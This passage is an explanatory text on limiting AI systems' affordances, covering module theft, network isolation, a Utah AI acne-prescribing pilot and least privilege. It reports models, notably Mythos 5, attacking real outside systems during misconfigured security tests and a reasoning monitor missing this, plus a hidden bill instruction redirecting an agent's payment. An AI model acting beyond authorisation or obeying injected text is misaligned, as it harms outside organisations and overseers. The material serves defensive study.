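If a developer filters its training data and never trains a full model, there is no full model to steal. GRAM always produces the full model first, and the developer has a reason to keep it because vetted users need it. Anyone who steals the full model's weights gets its knowledge of every subject without retraining.

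A thief may not need the complete set of weights. If a company publishes the weights of the limited version and keeps the virology module on its own servers, anyone who steals the module could add it to the published model and restore its knowledge of virology at once. In the 800-million-weight model, each module had only 49 million weights, about 6 per cent of the total. Destroying the module would therefore be safer, but the company's vetted users would then lose access to that knowledge too.

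A member of the public who uses the limited version through a website cannot restore the missing ability, even with a clever prompt. But the company can switch the module on, and so can anyone who takes over a vetted user's account or tricks the company into approving them.

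## Limiting what an AI system can reach: tools, networks and permitted actions

A developer can limit the actions available to a model without changing its knowledge or behaviour. A model by itself only produces text. To send an email, run a program or order a drug, it needs other software to act on that text, and whoever runs that software decides which actions to allow. These restrictions limit the model's affordances, the actions that its surroundings make possible.

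Siddiqui and colleagues treat control over tools as part of a third layer of protection, after the training data and the weights, and argue that no layer is enough on its own. A model without internet access can't attack a remote server, but it can still explain to a person how to do it. Limits on tools therefore work best against accidents and harmful actions by the AI system. They do much less to stop a user who wants dangerous advice and will act on it.

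### An instruction and a missing connection

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to analyse its sales records without using the internet. It can write "do not use the internet" in the agent's instructions, or it can run the agent on a machine that has no connection. The instruction fails if the model misreads it, treats the task as a reason for an exception, or follows a contrary instruction hidden in the records. A machine with no connection cannot load a web page, whatever the model does.

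Many real limits are less absolute than a missing connection. A firewall can allow traffic to only a few listed addresses, a calendar tool can allow reading but not editing, and a payment program can hold each transfer until a person approves it. A limit restricts affordances if it would hold even when the model tried its hardest to get past it, but a limit that depends on the model's cooperation is a behavioural restriction, however firmly it is worded.

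Barriers outside the model have their own weaknesses. A machine with no internet connection may share storage with a machine that has one. An agent that can write and run programs can build many of the tools it was not given, so the number of tools on its list is a poor guide to what it can do.

The limit also applies to one installation of the model, not to the weights themselves. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model chooses which tools to connect to it. Even on a company's own servers, an administrator can usually lift the limit by changing a setting. A user without that access has to find a flaw in how the limit is enforced.

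### An AI that can prescribe eight acne treatments

On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. The company says this is the first such pilot a US state regulator has authorised. Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a limited time to test a new service.

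In a Utah pilot, adults use an app called Nolla Derm to get acne treatment. They prove their identity, fill in a medical questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) explains that the AI then scores the severity of the acne and chooses from eight approved treatments, all applied to the skin. The pilot does not cover severe acne, and the company's clinicians handle any patient who needs a pill.

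*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports the company's claim that the system cannot write open-ended prescriptions or improvise treatments. If the prescribing software accepts only the eight treatments, this is a real limit on the system's actions. The underlying model may contain a lot of information about stronger drugs, and a patient may argue for one, but the software cannot issue it. If the company had only told the model to stay within the list, a persuasive patient might get it to prescribe something else.

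A contract reinforces the software's limits. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows the company to provide only the services in its approved proposal, and all parties must sign a written approval for any change. A programmer could probably add a ninth drug in a few minutes, so the approval requirement does more than the software to keep the list short.

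### The physicians' review

The list limits what the AI can prescribe, and a separate safeguard, review by physicians, is meant to catch bad choices among the permitted treatments. The list stays the same throughout the pilot, but the review loosens in three stages, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, also reported. The fullest account is in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's description:

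| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

Other reports give different details. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly ones in the third.

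The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs written approval from the state, 95 per cent agreement between the AI and the physicians, and no serious adverse events. These conditions are less demanding than they look. The company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations before the launch, which already met the agreement target. Even if none of 500 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious adverse events could still be as high as about 1 in 170.

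Checking only a sample instead of every prescription matters more than checking afterwards instead of beforehand. Suppose physicians would disagree with 4 per cent of prescriptions, in line with the company's figure. They would object to about 40 of every 1,000 prescriptions in the third stage, but a 10 per cent sample would include only about four of these. Nobody would review most of the other 36 unless the patient reported a problem.

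### What can still go wrong within the list

The company's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told reporters that the eight treatments' only side effects are irritation or dryness where the patient applies them. That is a good reason to start with acne, because if the AI chooses the wrong cream, the cream itself is unlikely to do lasting damage.

A wrong diagnosis could do more harm, because a patient may have a different skin condition that looks like acne in a photograph, and even a harmless cream would delay the right treatment. The list cannot prevent this because it contains only acne treatments. Some topical acne drugs are also unsuitable during pregnancy, so safety depends partly on which drugs are on the list and how accurately patients fill in the questionnaire.

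Patients may also stay on a treatment that isn't working. In an earlier pilot, an AI renews existing prescriptions, and the Utah Medical Board (2026) warned that people who get refills without an assessment could remain on poor treatment for months or years. Nolla Health has weekly check-ins, and its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that patients who do not improve are referred to a clinician. The check-ins should catch many such cases if patients answer them.

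A limit on prescriptions does not prevent other harms, such as misuse of the face scans. The state's agreement deals with these separately by forbidding the company to sell users' data or to disclaim liability in its terms of service for physical harm that the AI's output causes.

### Security tests with an accidental internet connection

Even a well-chosen barrier works only if it is actually in place. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and connected to the real internet.

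The incidents occurred in seven runs involving four models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Each run had roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The same outside partner had built all the tests. As is usual in such evaluations, the models ran without the security classifiers that protect the public products, which left the missing barrier as the main one.

The false statement in the prompt may have made things worse, because it gave the models a reason to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents largely to this confusion. After investigating further, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and reasoned in a biased way, disregarding evidence that they were on the real internet. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of its test with stronger signs that the systems were real, it still took harmful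 actions and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, although most of the reruns suggest this was partly luck.

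Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. To check isolation before the model starts, a small program inside the environment can try to reach several outside addresses, with the run going ahead only if every attempt fails. Engineers need to repeat the check because a later change to the settings can open a connection. They also need a network traffic log that the model cannot alter.

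Finding the incidents afterwards took far more work. The oldest happened in January, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August because its first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests with internet access. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of a connection. It found no further cases as serious as the first four.

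Anthropic also tested whether other safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. Fable 5's security classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that check an agent's actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. A monitor that examined the models' written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. A log of network connections is better evidence of whether a machine is offline than anything the model writes, because the model's reasoning doesn't affect what the log records.

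### Cutting the connection or filtering it

Removing the connection is easier to verify than filtering what passes through it. A filter has to handle every request correctly, whereas on an offline network any successful connection is a sign that something has gone wrong. Since the incidents, Anthropic has hardened the environments where it trains and tests models, and it now sets requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without the security classifiers.

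Offline training is probably worse preparation for a model that will later work on the web, because the model has to practise on saved pages and imitation websites, which behave less realistically than live ones. Cutting the connection also protects only training and testing. Customers expect the released model to search the web, so it needs different protection. A search tool can also supply knowledge that a developer has filtered out of the training data, so a connection that is harmless for one model may undo the main safeguard of another.

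### Behaviour behind an imperfect barrier

Barriers sometimes fail, so a model's behaviour when it finds a gap also matters. To study this, Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations and ran several models in them. Mythos 5 was the most likely to leave its closed-off environment or to act against systems outside the exercise. In one simulation, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

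A simple calculation shows why this is important. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks, the barrier has a gap in 1 per cent of them, and each model uses a gap as often as it took harmful actions in that simulation:

expected breaches = number of tasks × share with a gap × share of gaps that the model uses

With Mythos 5, the company should expect 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 80 breaches, and with either of the newer models about 30. Halving the number of gaps would halve both figures. Switching from Mythos 5 to a newer model would therefore prevent about 50 breaches, compared with 40 from halving the gaps, and the company can do both.

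The calculation assumes a model finds gaps only by chance. A model that searches for them would find more, and a more capable model would probably find more than a weaker one.

The result may also not carry over to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. But a 30 per cent rate is too high to rely on the model to avoid harmful actions if the network settings are wrong.

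### Least privilege

Least privilege is a long-standing rule in computer security that every person or program should have only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. The administrator starts by allowing nothing and adds permissions one at a time, instead of starting with full access and blocking whatever seems dangerous.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle bills from its suppliers:

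| Step | Access the agent needs | Access it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Collect new bills | Reading one folder | The company's other files |
| Compare them with orders | Reading the order records | Changing the orders |
| Prepare payments | Creating drafts | Sending money |

These restrictions also protect the company from outsiders. A dishonest supplier could hide a line in a bill that instructs the agent to pay a different account. The agent might obey, but it can only draft the payment, so an employee has a chance to notice the wrong account before the company sends any money.

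Permissions have to be judged together as well as one by one. An agent that can read confidential files but cannot send anything out is unlikely to leak them. If someone later lets it email outside addresses, a hidden instruction in a single message could make it send the files to a stranger.

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task requires. In Anthropic's security tests, that would have meant a connection only to the target machine. Nolla Health's system follows the rule fairly closely, since it can issue only eight treatments, all for one condition. The rule is much harder to apply to open-ended tasks. If an agent has to find out why a company's website is slow, nobody can list in advance all the access it will need, and it may have to ask for more as it works.

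### What the limits cost and why they loosen

An agent is useful largely because of its tools. A programming agent that cannot run programs has to guess whether its code works, and a research agent without web access cannot look up anything recent. When an agent lacks a permission, a person has to do that part of the job. In the first stage of the Utah pilot, two physicians check every prescription, so patients avoid a visit but doctors may save little time. Doctors save most of the time later, when the AI prescribes alone.

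People also tend to review actions less carefully as they approve more of them. An employee who has approved 200 correct payments in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully, and may ask to let the agent send small payments without approval. Checking each action with a classifier, as Claude Code does, reduces interruptions but replaces a firm limit with a judgement that can be wrong. Those classifiers would have missed one of three incidents.

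Utah has already widened what it permits AI to do. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* covers an earlier pilot in which an AI renews prescriptions written by a licensed provider, whereas Nolla Health's AI writes new ones. Fadul hopes to include patients aged 13 and over, and sees promise in using AI to treat influenza and urinary tract infections. The company is also exploring birth control.

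Widening access in response to good results is reasonable, and Utah has some safeguards against doing so carelessly. Every change needs signatures, and the company sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes. Members of the state's medical licensing board also helped develop the Nolla pilot, after the board complained that nobody had consulted it about the earlier one.

But success with one set of permissions is weak evidence that a larger set would be safe. Acne is a safe place to start because the treatments stay on the skin, whereas drugs for influenza, urinary infections and contraception mostly act on the whole body. A year without serious harm from eight creams would give some evidence of how well the AI recognises acne, but very little of how safely it could prescribe pills.
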